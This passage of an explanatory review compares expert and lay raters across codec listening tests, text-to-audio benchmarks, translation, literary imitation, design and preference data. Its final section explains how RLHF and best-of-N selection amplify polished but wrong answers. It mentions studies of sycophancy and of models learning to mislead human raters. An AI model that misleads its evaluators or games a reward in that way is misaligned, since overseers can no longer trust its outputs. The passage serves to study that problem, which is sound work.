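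Rumsey, Zielinski and colleagues (2005), in *Relationships between experienced listener ratings of multichannel audio quality*, found a difference between experienced and naive listeners that better hearing would not remove. They degraded surround-sound recordings in two ways. In some versions they removed part of the frequency range, which makes the sound duller or thinner, and in others they combined channels so that the sound came from fewer directions. Many naive listeners said which versions they preferred, and the researchers tried to predict those preferences from experienced listeners' ratings.

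The experienced listeners' overall quality ratings predicted the preferences adequately. A formula with separate terms for two kinds of fidelity did better:

predicted preference = a + b × (timbral fidelity) + c × (spatial fidelity).

Timbral fidelity is how closely the tone of the sound matches the original. In the University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress*, listeners grading it had to ignore any change in where sounds came from. Spatial fidelity covers those changes, with one rating for the area between the front loudspeakers and another for everything outside it. Rumsey and colleagues found that the weights of these two spatial ratings differed between naive and experienced listeners.

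*Comparison of basic audio quality* (Zieliński, Rumsey and colleagues, 2005) reported that timbre mattered more than spatial quality to an experienced panel listening to surround recordings for the home. *On the relative importance of spatial and timbral fidelities* (Rumsey and colleagues, 2005) also found that timbre dominated, though spatial fidelity still explained a substantial part of the overall grade.

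Two listeners who hear the same faults can rank systems differently if they give timbre and space different weights. Suppose one system scores 50 for timbre and 90 for space, and another scores 90 for timbre and 50 for space. A listener who gives timbre 70% of the weight prefers the second system, 78 to 62. A listener who gives it 40% prefers the first, 74 to 66. Some of the difference that Rumsey and colleagues found may also come from the questions, because the experienced listeners judged fidelity to an original and the naive listeners said what they liked.

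In studies of spatial sound, experienced and inexperienced listeners also agree broadly but differ on particular points. For *Evaluation of Spatial Audio Reproduction Methods (Part 1)* (2017), Francombe, Brookes and Mason played seven recordings over eight reproduction systems and collected the words listeners used to describe the differences. Experienced listeners produced 27 attributes and inexperienced ones 24, but only ten were closely related across the groups, and the experienced listeners' terms were more technical. In *Determining and labeling the preference dimensions of spatial audio replay* (2016), Francombe and colleagues found that everyone favoured surround systems. Trained listeners liked headphones more than untrained listeners did, but the dimension on which they disagreed accounted for very little of the variation in preference.

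### Online crowds and AI codecs

Most of the listeners in these studies sat in a laboratory, but people who rate the outputs of generative models often work at home, on their own headphones, for a crowdsourcing site. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) of Cisco compared two such crowds with expert listeners at the company.

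The researchers tested four codecs on 40 clean recordings of English speech, averaging 6.4 seconds. Opus at 16 kbit/s and EVS at 6 kbit/s use traditional signal processing. The Webex AI Codec and EnCodec, both at 6 kbit/s, use neural networks to rebuild speech from very little data. Four to six in-house experts rated each file in a quiet room with wired headphones. The online listeners came from Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Results became stable at about 15 responses per item on Prolific and 25 on MTurk. The researchers repeated both online tests several months later.

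They then correlated the average marks for each file:

| Tests compared | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific, either run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and MTurk, first run | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Experts and MTurk, second run | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prolific, first and second run | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MTurk, first and second run | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Prolific and MTurk listeners both ranked the four codecs in the same order as the experts. Prolific listeners' scores were also similar to the experts'. MTurk listeners' scores clustered towards the top of the scale and differed more from the experts', particularly for mid-quality codecs such as EVS and the Webex AI Codec.

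A crowd's marks can correlate highly with experts' marks and still be inflated. If experts give four codecs 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a crowd gives them 58, 70, 82 and 94, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the crowd nearly doubled the worst codec's mark and shrunk every gap. The MTurk crowd also reproduced its own marks almost exactly months later. Its inflation was a shared error, meaning that many raters erred in the same direction, so repeating the test or adding more raters would not have removed it.

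Lechler and colleagues changed the usual procedure considerably. They admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks with a success rate above 97%. Workers then had to recognise spoken digits in noise and pass a practice question by rating the original highest and the anchor lowest, with feedback and up to three attempts. The researchers shortened the recordings, recommended no more than six versions per screen, and removed the loop function because earlier work had found that non-experts seldom used it. Removing it simplified the task but also took away the tool experts rely on most to detect small faults.

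Lechler and colleagues also relaxed the rule for excluding listeners after the test. ITU-R's MUSHRA rules exclude listeners who too often rate the hidden reference below 90. Lechler and colleagues excluded listeners who, on more than 20% of the questions in a block, either rated the anchor above the hidden reference or gave identical ratings to everything except the anchor. A listener could therefore rate the hidden reference 70 and a codec 80 and still pass. Like MUSHRA's rules, this one mainly catches inattentive listeners.

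They were stricter than ITU-R about individual marks. They deleted any mark far enough outside the middle half of the marks, whereas ITU-R has organisers first find out whether the listener made a mistake, which is hard to do with an anonymous worker. But if only one listener in 15 notices a real fault and marks the file down, their rule can delete the only evidence of it.

The choice of anchor also mattered. In a pilot, the researchers used a low-pass filtered recording, MUSHRA's traditional anchor. Listeners found quality harder to judge because they had no common measure for the anchor's muffled sound and the codecs' different kind of faults. Opus at 6 kbit/s, which produces faults of the same general type as the codecs, worked better.

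### Screening when the best systems are nearly perfect

The usual exclusion rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by removing people who did their best. In an early example, *Autovocoder* (Webber, Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues, 2022) used 45 listeners recruited on Prolific to test a vocoder, a program that rebuilds a speech waveform from a compact description of it. Each screen had seven unlabelled versions of a sentence: three from the paper's own vocoder at different settings, two from a neural vocoder called HiFi-GAN, one from an older algorithm, and the original. Listeners had to find the original and give it 100.

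Each listener saw 20 screens. The MUSHRA rule excluded anyone who rated the original below 90 on more than three of them, which removed 28 people and left 17. Webber and colleagues attributed the exclusions to the difficulty of telling the original from the best version of each vocoder. Among the 17, the ratings for those three versions didn't differ significantly, and an analysis of all 45 listeners gave broadly similar results.

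The 17 who passed probably did not have better hearing. A listener who can't tell the three best versions apart can give all of them 95 and pass. Another listener with the same hearing may follow the instructions more boldly, guess which one is the original and mark the other two down. That guess will be wrong two times out of three, and the listener will then fail for marking down the original. If the 17 had passed by hearing the difference, their marks for the original should have stood out from their marks for the other two. The rule probably sorted people by how generously they marked, which would explain why it made so little difference to the results.

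Screening may still be necessary for such systems despite the similar results. The results also don't show that the best vocoders were indistinguishable from real speech, because the test lacked the hard anchors that ITU-R requires for that conclusion.

### When differing from the original is no longer a fault

Listening tests such as BS.1116 count any audible difference from the original as damage. But Lechler and colleagues point out that a generative system's output can differ meaningfully from the original without sounding any worse. For example, a neural codec that lacks the data to copy a breath exactly can invent a natural-sounding one, and a listener who hears the difference hasn't necessarily found a flaw.

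Software has the same difficulty. Lechler and colleagues added two more codecs and compared the Prolific marks with automatic quality measures. Three older measures, PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL, calculate how far the output departs from the original. Their correlations with listeners' marks were 0.79, 0.78 and 0.69 for traditional codecs, but fell to 0.58, 0.69 and 0.30 for neural codecs, which all three scored too low. Two measures that don't use the original did poorly on both kinds of codec. SCOREQ, a neural network that compares the output with the original in a different way, had a correlation of roughly 0.8 for both. Comparing the output with the original is therefore still useful, provided that the comparison ignores differences that people don't mind.

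Generative systems can also make errors that leave the sound clean. When a traditional codec runs short of data, speech tends to become rough or muffled, so the listener knows that something is missing. A generative codec might replace a half-lost "fifty" with a clear "fifteen", or keep every word but make the voice sound more like someone else's. Listening for distortion gives an audio engineer no special advantage in detecting these errors. Anyone who checks the words against the original can find the wrong number, and the best judge of the voice may be someone who knows the speaker well.

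An overall quality score is a poor measure of wrong words, even when listeners notice them, because each listener decides how many points to deduct. It is better to ask listeners about the words separately. Lechler and colleagues mention an online version of the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, in which listeners hear a word and choose between two that differ in one sound. They also expect native speakers to be better judges of intelligibility.

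Listeners can't entirely separate the words from the sound. Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel had people rate the sound quality of ordinary German sentences and matching sentences made of German-sounding nonsense. Listeners, especially less experienced ones, rated the nonsense slightly higher. This suggests that people notice damage a little more readily when they know what the speaker should be saying.

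### Sounds that have no original

Text-to-audio systems produce sound from a written description. Many recordings would correctly match the prompt "Thunder and a gentle rain", and none of them is the original. Organisers therefore have no hidden reference, so they can't screen listeners with the BS.1116 t-test.

*AudioEval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 126,000 ratings of 4,200 clips from 24 generative audio systems. Three people with degrees in music performance or music education rated every clip. Nine lay raters, all in their twenties, divided the same clips so that three of them rated each one. Everyone scored five qualities from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded a record if someone's ratings of the same clip differed by more than two points, which checked reliability but not discrimination. The music graduates counted as experts because of their education, and nobody tested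 whether they could detect the faults these systems produce.

The same team's *TTA-Bench* (2025), which supplied some of the clips, gives separate averages for an expert group and a crowd. These are the means over its ten systems, on prompts that mostly describe everyday scenes:

| Quality | Crowd | Experts | Crowd minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.8 | 2.8 | +1.0 |
| Complexity | 3.5 | 2.9 | +0.6 |
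| Usefulness | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Technical quality | 5.2 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Match with the text | 5.2 | 6.5 | −1.3 |

The gaps in AudioEval run in the same directions, except that the two groups scored usefulness almost identically. Experts enjoyed the clips less than naive listeners did but gave more credit for clean sound and for following the prompt, whereas with codecs they had simply been harsher. A single question about which clip is better would have combined these opposing gaps in one answer.

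The experts also separated the systems more sharply, with average scores for technical quality that spanned 3.4 points, against just under 2 for the crowd. The crowd scored two related systems, AudioLDM and AudioLDM 2, almost the same, at 5.25 and 5.29. The experts gave them 3.44 and 6.84, the lowest and highest marks in the table. A flaw that only experts could hear would produce this pattern, but the averages can't confirm that the experts were right, because there was no original recording or planted fault to check them against. On a second set of prompts, which described unusual combinations of sounds, the experts reversed the order, giving 6.16 to AudioLDM and 5.07 to AudioLDM 2.

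The two groups also agreed less on the unusual prompts. The rank correlation between their technical quality scores works out at about 0.63 on the first set of prompts but only 0.13 on the unusual ones. The experts' favourite, Tango 2, came eighth with the crowd, and the experts' last choice, AudioGen, came fourth. The crowd's scores were all within a point of one another, so small shifts could change its ranking, and a few raters' habits can easily cause such shifts in a small panel. Even so, the agreement is much weaker than in the codec studies.

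In AudioEval, experts and lay raters also agreed more about systems than about individual clips. The correlation between their ratings was above 0.66 on every quality when the researchers averaged each system's clips (about 175 per system), but between 0.37 and 0.57 for individual clips. A developer choosing between two systems can use the averages. But a preference pair compares two individual clips, so someone who trains a model on lay raters' choices relies on the weaker clip-level agreement.

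A program may match these experts' ratings more closely than lay raters do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a language model that accepts audio to predict the experts' ratings. On held-out clips, including some from systems not in its training data, its predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.70 or more for all five qualities. The comparison with lay raters is rough because the two sets of clips differed, and a model trained this way also learns the three experts' personal rating habits.

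### What a crowd can settle

A crowd is good enough for ranking systems whose faults most people can hear. Lechler and colleagues recommend using their crowd to check a codec repeatedly during development, when speed matters and the developer mainly wants to know whether the new version is better. They say official certification may still need experts, because it requires laboratories to compare absolute scores.

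A developer can sometimes correct a crowd's absolute scores by having experts rate some of the same items. If the crowd differs only in using a higher or narrower part of the scale, a z-transform will align the two sets of scores, as it did for Schinkel-Bielefeld and colleagues. But rescaling can't separate items that the crowd scored the same, such as a good codec and an excellent one that both received 95.

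Comparing outputs that differ by small faults requires listeners who have shown they can hear those faults, and such comparisons become more common as models improve. Early in training, one output in a pair may be full of noise while the other is clean, and almost anybody can choose correctly. Later, both sound clean, and the difference may be a smeared consonant that lasts a few hundredths of a second. The crowd's labels then become less informative, even if the same people work just as carefully.

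## Where experts and lay raters disagree about text, code and design

In a codec test, listeners can check every version against the original recording, and a translation's source text serves much the same purpose. A short story or a web page has no such reference, so when experts and lay raters disagree about one, it is harder to tell whether the experts noticed a fault or just have different tastes.

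### Errors in translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2020, its raters scored passages from 0 to 100. The Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each system's English with a human translation, so they didn't need to read Chinese. The English-to-German raters were researchers and translators.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators judge the same texts again. For each language pair, six translators shared ten versions, two or three of them by people, and three translators rated every passage. They used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater highlights each error, names its type and marks it as major or minor. The penalty for a passage is

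5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors),

except that a minor punctuation slip adds only 0.1 and a passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. One seriously mistranslated word and two awkward phrases therefore cost 7 points.

The professionals ranked the translations very differently from WMT's crowd workers. The crowd had placed a human translation from Chinese last of the nine versions it scored. The professionals placed the same translation second, with an average penalty of 3.62, against 5.03 for the best machine translation. Only another human translation, which the crowd hadn't scored, ranked higher. DiDi NLP, a system that the crowd had ranked second, fell to ninth out of ten.

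The professionals differed from the crowd in method as well as expertise. To separate the two, Freitag and colleagues asked a crowd and another group of professionals to rate translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd gave all ten Chinese-to-English translations between 4.83 and 5.11, with a machine translation scoring highest. The professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and no machine translation more than 4.03. Since both groups used the same scale, most of the difference must have come from the raters. The crowd's high, tightly bunched scores resemble those that Mechanical Turk listeners gave to codecs.

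Naive raters can also underrate good translations. Linguists produced one of the German versions by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, and the crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate. A system trained on such preferences would tend to translate more literally.

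WMT now has its raters mark errors too. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and a simpler method, Error Span Annotation, as the de facto standards for WMT campaigns. In Error Span Annotation, raters highlight errors and label them minor or major without naming their type, then score the passage from 0 to 100. WMT's 2025 data cover 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 383 raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems for the 2026 campaign.

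Asking raters to mark errors doesn't ensure that they find them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two more groups judge English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, seven by leading systems and one by a human. One group were native Russian speakers with verified advanced English, who weren't required to have translation experience. The other were 13 professional translators who had passed a practical test in correcting translations.

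| | WMT's raters | Bilingual raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

(The professionals graded severity from 1 to 5. The table counts grades 4 and 5 as major and grades 2 and 3 as minor, and leaves out grade 1 except in the total.)

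The professionals marked about seven times as many errors as WMT's raters, but professional training explains only part of this. The bilingual raters, who used nearly the same procedure as WMT's raters, marked five times as many errors as they did. The bilinguals had met stricter language requirements and spent four times as long on each passage. The professionals marked only slightly more major errors than the bilinguals, and nearly all their extra marks were for minor errors.

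But the two groups often marked different errors. The bilinguals found 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, and the professionals found 65% of those that the bilinguals marked. Either both groups missed many errors or some of the marks weren't real errors. Popov and colleagues also report that the professionals found 90% of the errors marked by WMT's raters, but that figure is inflated because they counted a passage as complete overlap if WMT's raters marked nothing in it. Those raters marked an average of 0.65 errors per passage, so at least a third of the passages must have had no marks.

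The study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of time and method, because the professionals used a more detailed form, took longer and earned twice as much per hour. Still, their scores were much more useful for telling good systems apart. On these passages, the scores from WMT's raters divided the eight translations into only two reliably different groups, while the bilinguals' scores gave six and the professionals' gave seven. Tripling the number of bilingual raters per passage made the scores steadier but still gave six groups.

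The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation came first for fluency, at 87 out of 100, but third for accuracy, at 81, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each rater gives to the two qualities.

### Imitations of famous authors

Readers of fiction can't prove a sentence wrong by checking it against a source text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether trained and untrained readers would still prefer different writing. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude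 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions: 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

Judges then saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

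On writing quality, the odds ratio for AI was 0.13 among the MFA readers and 1.82 among the general readers. A value below 1 favours the human passage and a value above 1 favours the AI, but these numbers make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. With only two passages to choose from, those odds are inverses of each other, so

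odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²,

where p is the share of choices that went to the AI. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the MFA readers picked the AI passage 27% of the time, and 1.82 means that the general readers picked it 57% of the time.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI, with the odds ratio in brackets:

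| | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only: writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompting only: closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| After fine-tuning: writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| After fine-tuning: closeness to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Fine-tuning reversed the MFA readers' preference and strengthened the general readers' preference. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better with prompting alone.

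The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that the MFA readers disliked and the general readers didn't mind or didn't notice. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, MFA readers less often chose those that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written, while general readers didn't penalise them. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and MFA readers' choices before fine-tuning, and for nothing measurable afterwards. Clichés therefore behave like an error that only experts penalise, but they explain only a small part of what put the MFA readers off.

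*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same contest, this time with 131 lay judges and a majority verdict for each pair. Experts preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and lay judges preferred it in 44%. The experts' figure is higher than the 73% in the earlier analysis largely because of the majority voting. If three independent readers each choose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

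After fine-tuning, the majority verdict favored the AI in 62.2% of pairs among experts and 68.9% among lay judges. This 6.7-point gap isn't statistically significant, whereas the larger, earlier analysis found a significant gap of 12 points. With only 90 fine-tuned pairs, the 6.7-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so the smaller analysis can't rule out a 12-point gap.

### What readers look for

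The judges in the follow-up also explained their choices. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call the writing moving or powerful without saying why. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, what the passage revealed about a character's inner life, and whether an image or a change of rhythm served the story.

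Some of these explanations concern faults that a lay reader could easily miss. Two experts independently criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and one found it condescending. Others concern qualities that both groups noticed but valued differently. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. In another pair, an expert admired a passage's idiosyncratic voice, while a lay judge found it hard to follow and preferred the simpler passage.

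The reasons people give for their choices aren't always the real ones, and experts may use simpler criteria than they think. When the researchers later told the writers that they had preferred AI passages, one admitted looking "primarily for just readability". Others said they had lost confidence in their ability to judge writing.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to infer what readers care about from their ratings alone. They combined five datasets, totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each story they calculated 17 features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. They then trained a model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, based on the differences between the stories' features. They profiled each reader by how much that reader's model relied on each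 feature.

A clustering program sorted the profiles into two groups without data on who was an expert. One group was mostly lay readers, whose models relied on sentence length, nested clauses, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose models relied more on variety of topics, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Literature students appeared in both groups.

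This evidence that experts attend to different things has a serious weakness, because each dataset had its own stories and only one kind of reader. Business students rated film synopses by average writers and a small language model. Critics rated synopses by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron, or AI stories alongside fiction from *The New Yorker*. A feature can help predict ratings only if it varies between the stories. If all the stories in a dataset had sentences of similar length, sentence length would seem unimportant whoever the readers were. The clusters may therefore partly reflect differences between the stories rather than between the readers.

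The same problem affects the overall preferences. Readers preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons in the business students' dataset and 2.2% in the dataset with *New Yorker* stories, but the human writing was also much stronger in the second. The imitation experiment is better evidence of a difference between readers, because both groups judged the same passages. Marco and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how the two kinds of reader might differ, and giving both the same stories could test it.

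### How far experts agree

If experts prefer different outputs because they notice real faults, they should agree with one another more than lay raters do. In the imitation experiment, they did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. If chance agreement is estimated from each group's overall choices, two MFA readers would agree about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers would agree about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The general readers' preference for AI prose was therefore a slight overall preference among hundreds of people who agreed about individual passages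 only a little more often than chance.

The MFA readers' kappa for quality rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning had removed most of the machine habits they spotted, so spotting the same habits was not the only reason they agreed. They seem to share broader standards, which may come from studying in similar programmes as well as from noticing more. A reward model trained on their choices would learn those standards along with any dislike of clichés.

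Professional translators reach similar levels of agreement. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives agreement between MQM raters as about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. The translators also differed in severity. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the harshest Chinese-to-English rater gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, although all raters scored roughly the same amount of output from each system.

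Designers agree less. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years' experience for *AUV-BENCH*, a set of tests of how well AI models judge and design web pages. The designers studied 40 example pages that illustrated the scale, then rated 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with three designers rating each page. The researchers discarded the ratings of seven designers who gave the same extreme score every time, so a professional background evidently did not guarantee careful work.

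The researchers measured agreement among the rest with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same 0 and 1 as kappa but gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. Averaging several designers helps. If one designer's rating has reliability r, the average of k designers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r at about 0.37, the combined ratings of three designers have a reliability of 0.64, which matches the figure Deng and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8 would take seven designers. But this calculation treats every difference between designers as error, so it can hide real differences in taste, as pooling did with the pork tasters.

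The study had no lay raters, and its scores don't show whether the designers missed faults or weighed them differently. The same benchmark could help to answer this, because it includes 660 test cases with planted design faults, such as irregular spacing or inconsistent styling, meant to test AI models. Showing these pages to designers and lay raters would reveal who notices the faults, much as anchors do in a listening test.

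Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, they rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These shifts are small, and the percentages are a rough guide at best because they could come from as few as eight scores. Still, a model trained to reproduce the original scores exactly would learn some judgements the experts no longer held.

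Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. They then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, using either the person's background alone or the background plus the written criteria. Adding the criteria made the model worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so they may have described how they thought they judged rather than how they actually did. This is a reason to be cautious about rubrics written by experts, although a larger model might have used the criteria better than the small one in the experiment.

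Some disagreement between experts disappears once they talk. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers compared pairs of summaries. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing them. They may have pointed out things their colleagues had overlooked, or they may have given way to whoever argued most confidently. A majority vote among three raters, without discussion, raised agreement across the whole dataset only from 72% to 77%.

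### Disagreements that expertise doesn't explain

Most chatbot requests don't require a specialist such as a literary critic or translator, and raters of ordinary answers often disagree for reasons that have little to do with expertise. *Diverging Preferences* examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. After excluding cases where every rater had only a slight preference or none, it found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

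They then read samples of the disputed pairs to work out why. The main causes were as follows, and a pair could have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A vague request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
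| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |

Raters who are better at finding faults would help with the errors, but they couldn't tell whether someone who asks about necklaces wants a 53-word answer or a 356-word one. When a request is vague, rewriting the prompt may help a company more than hiring specialists. Even a dispute over technical detail may depend on who the answer is for. An expert may prefer the precise explanation because it is more correct, while a beginner may prefer the one they can understand.

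These figures don't show how often errors occur that only a specialist would recognise. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, so they could have overlooked such errors themselves. And if all four raters miss a mistake, they may agree on the wrong answer, which keeps the pair out of the sample because it includes only disagreements.

Code shows this most clearly because software can check the answer. In the security test, the programmers mostly rated the two programs equally secure even when an automatic analyser found a difference in security, so a study of their disagreements would have missed most of the problem.

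The table below covers these domains. Kappa and alpha depend on the rating scale and on how much the items vary, so values in the last column are only loosely comparable between rows.

| Domain | What experts catch | Gap between experts and others | How far experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary imitation, prompting only | Clichés, over-explanation, a false or generic voice | Experts chose AI 27% of the time, general readers 57% | κ = 0.41 on quality (general readers 0.08) |
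| Literary imitation after fine-tuning | Fewer obvious machine habits; mainly voice and style | Experts chose AI 58% of the time, general readers 70% | κ = 0.67 on quality (general readers 0.12) |
| Translation | Subtle mistranslations and unnatural phrasing; also the merits of a free translation | Professionals marked 4.66 errors per passage, careful bilinguals 3.34, WMT's raters 0.65 | About 0.58 for English to German, 0.41 for Chinese to English |
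| Web design | Problems with layout, colour, type and consistency | No lay comparison | α = 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Business proposals | Technical and commercial weaknesses | No lay comparison | The same expert repeated 37.5% of scores after three months |
| Summaries | Missing or misleading content | No direct comparison | 65% to 80% before discussion, about 95% after |
| Code | Programs that give wrong results, but often not security holes | No lay comparison | No comparable figure |

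## What training does with errors that raters miss

Raters who overlook a fault choose between outputs by what they can see, such as fluent prose, a neat layout or a confident tone. If the faulty output looks better, most of them will pick it. Their mistakes are then systematic rather than random, and training handles the two very differently.

### Why more votes don't help

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question twice. One answer is polished but contains a wrong step, and the other is plain but right. Each naive rater picks the wrong answer with probability 0.8. If a company asks five of them and keeps the majority verdict, the wrong answer wins with probability

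10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Suppose five other raters can follow the proof but are often careless. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 41 such raters would be right about 90% of the time. Adding raters to the first panel, by contrast, makes its majority more likely to be wrong.

A reward model fitted to the first panel's individual choices scores the wrong answer higher than the right one by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Training on majority verdicts instead doubles this gap to about 2.79, because 94% of the labels then favour the wrong answer. A model fitted to the careless panel's individual choices scores the right answer higher, but by only 0.41.

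A few experts won't reverse the first panel's preference. If experts pick the wrong answer with probability 0.1 and supply a share e of the labels, the share of labels favouring the wrong answer is

0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e,

which falls below one half only when e is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

| Labels from experts | Labels favouring the wrong answer | Wrong answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
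| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 38% | −0.49 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

A company that buys a fifth of its labels from experts roughly halves the wrong answer's lead but still rewards that answer. The 43% threshold applies only to pairs with this kind of fault, so experts needn't label that share of the whole dataset if the company can identify those pairs.

### How optimisation magnifies the lead

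How often the trained generator gives the wrong answer depends on its old odds and on τ, as well as on the raters' 80% preference. Under the usual objective, which subtracts τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reward, the best generator multiplies the old odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/τ). With a gap of ln 4, that factor is 4^(1/τ). If the generator gave the polished wrong answer 10% of the time before training, it will give it 31% of the time when τ is 1, 64% when τ is 0.5 and 97% when τ is 0.25. With the careless panel's scores, the rate falls to 7%, 5% and 2% at the same three settings.

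Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, training changes its frequency by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the feature's frequency before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. When p is close to 0 or 1, the change is small, so training can't do much to spread a fault that the generator almost never produces. The exponential also gives the highest scores extra weight. A few flawed answers with very high scores can therefore make the flaw more common under strong optimisation, even if flawed answers score worse on average.

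Some companies skip this training and use the reward model to pick the best of N answers, which has a similar effect. If 10% of answers are polished but wrong and the reward model always scores those highest, it picks a wrong answer whenever the N answers include one. That happens 57% of the time with eight answers and 81% with 16.

Training also makes earlier tests of raters outdated. Suppose raters catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and nine-tenths of the errors in the test data are obvious. They catch 87.5% of errors overall. Training then removes most of the obvious errors, because raters penalise them, and four-fifths of the remaining errors are subtle. With the same detection rates for each type, the raters now catch only 35% overall.

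### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to real people. They had raters judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and checked the verdicts against known answers.

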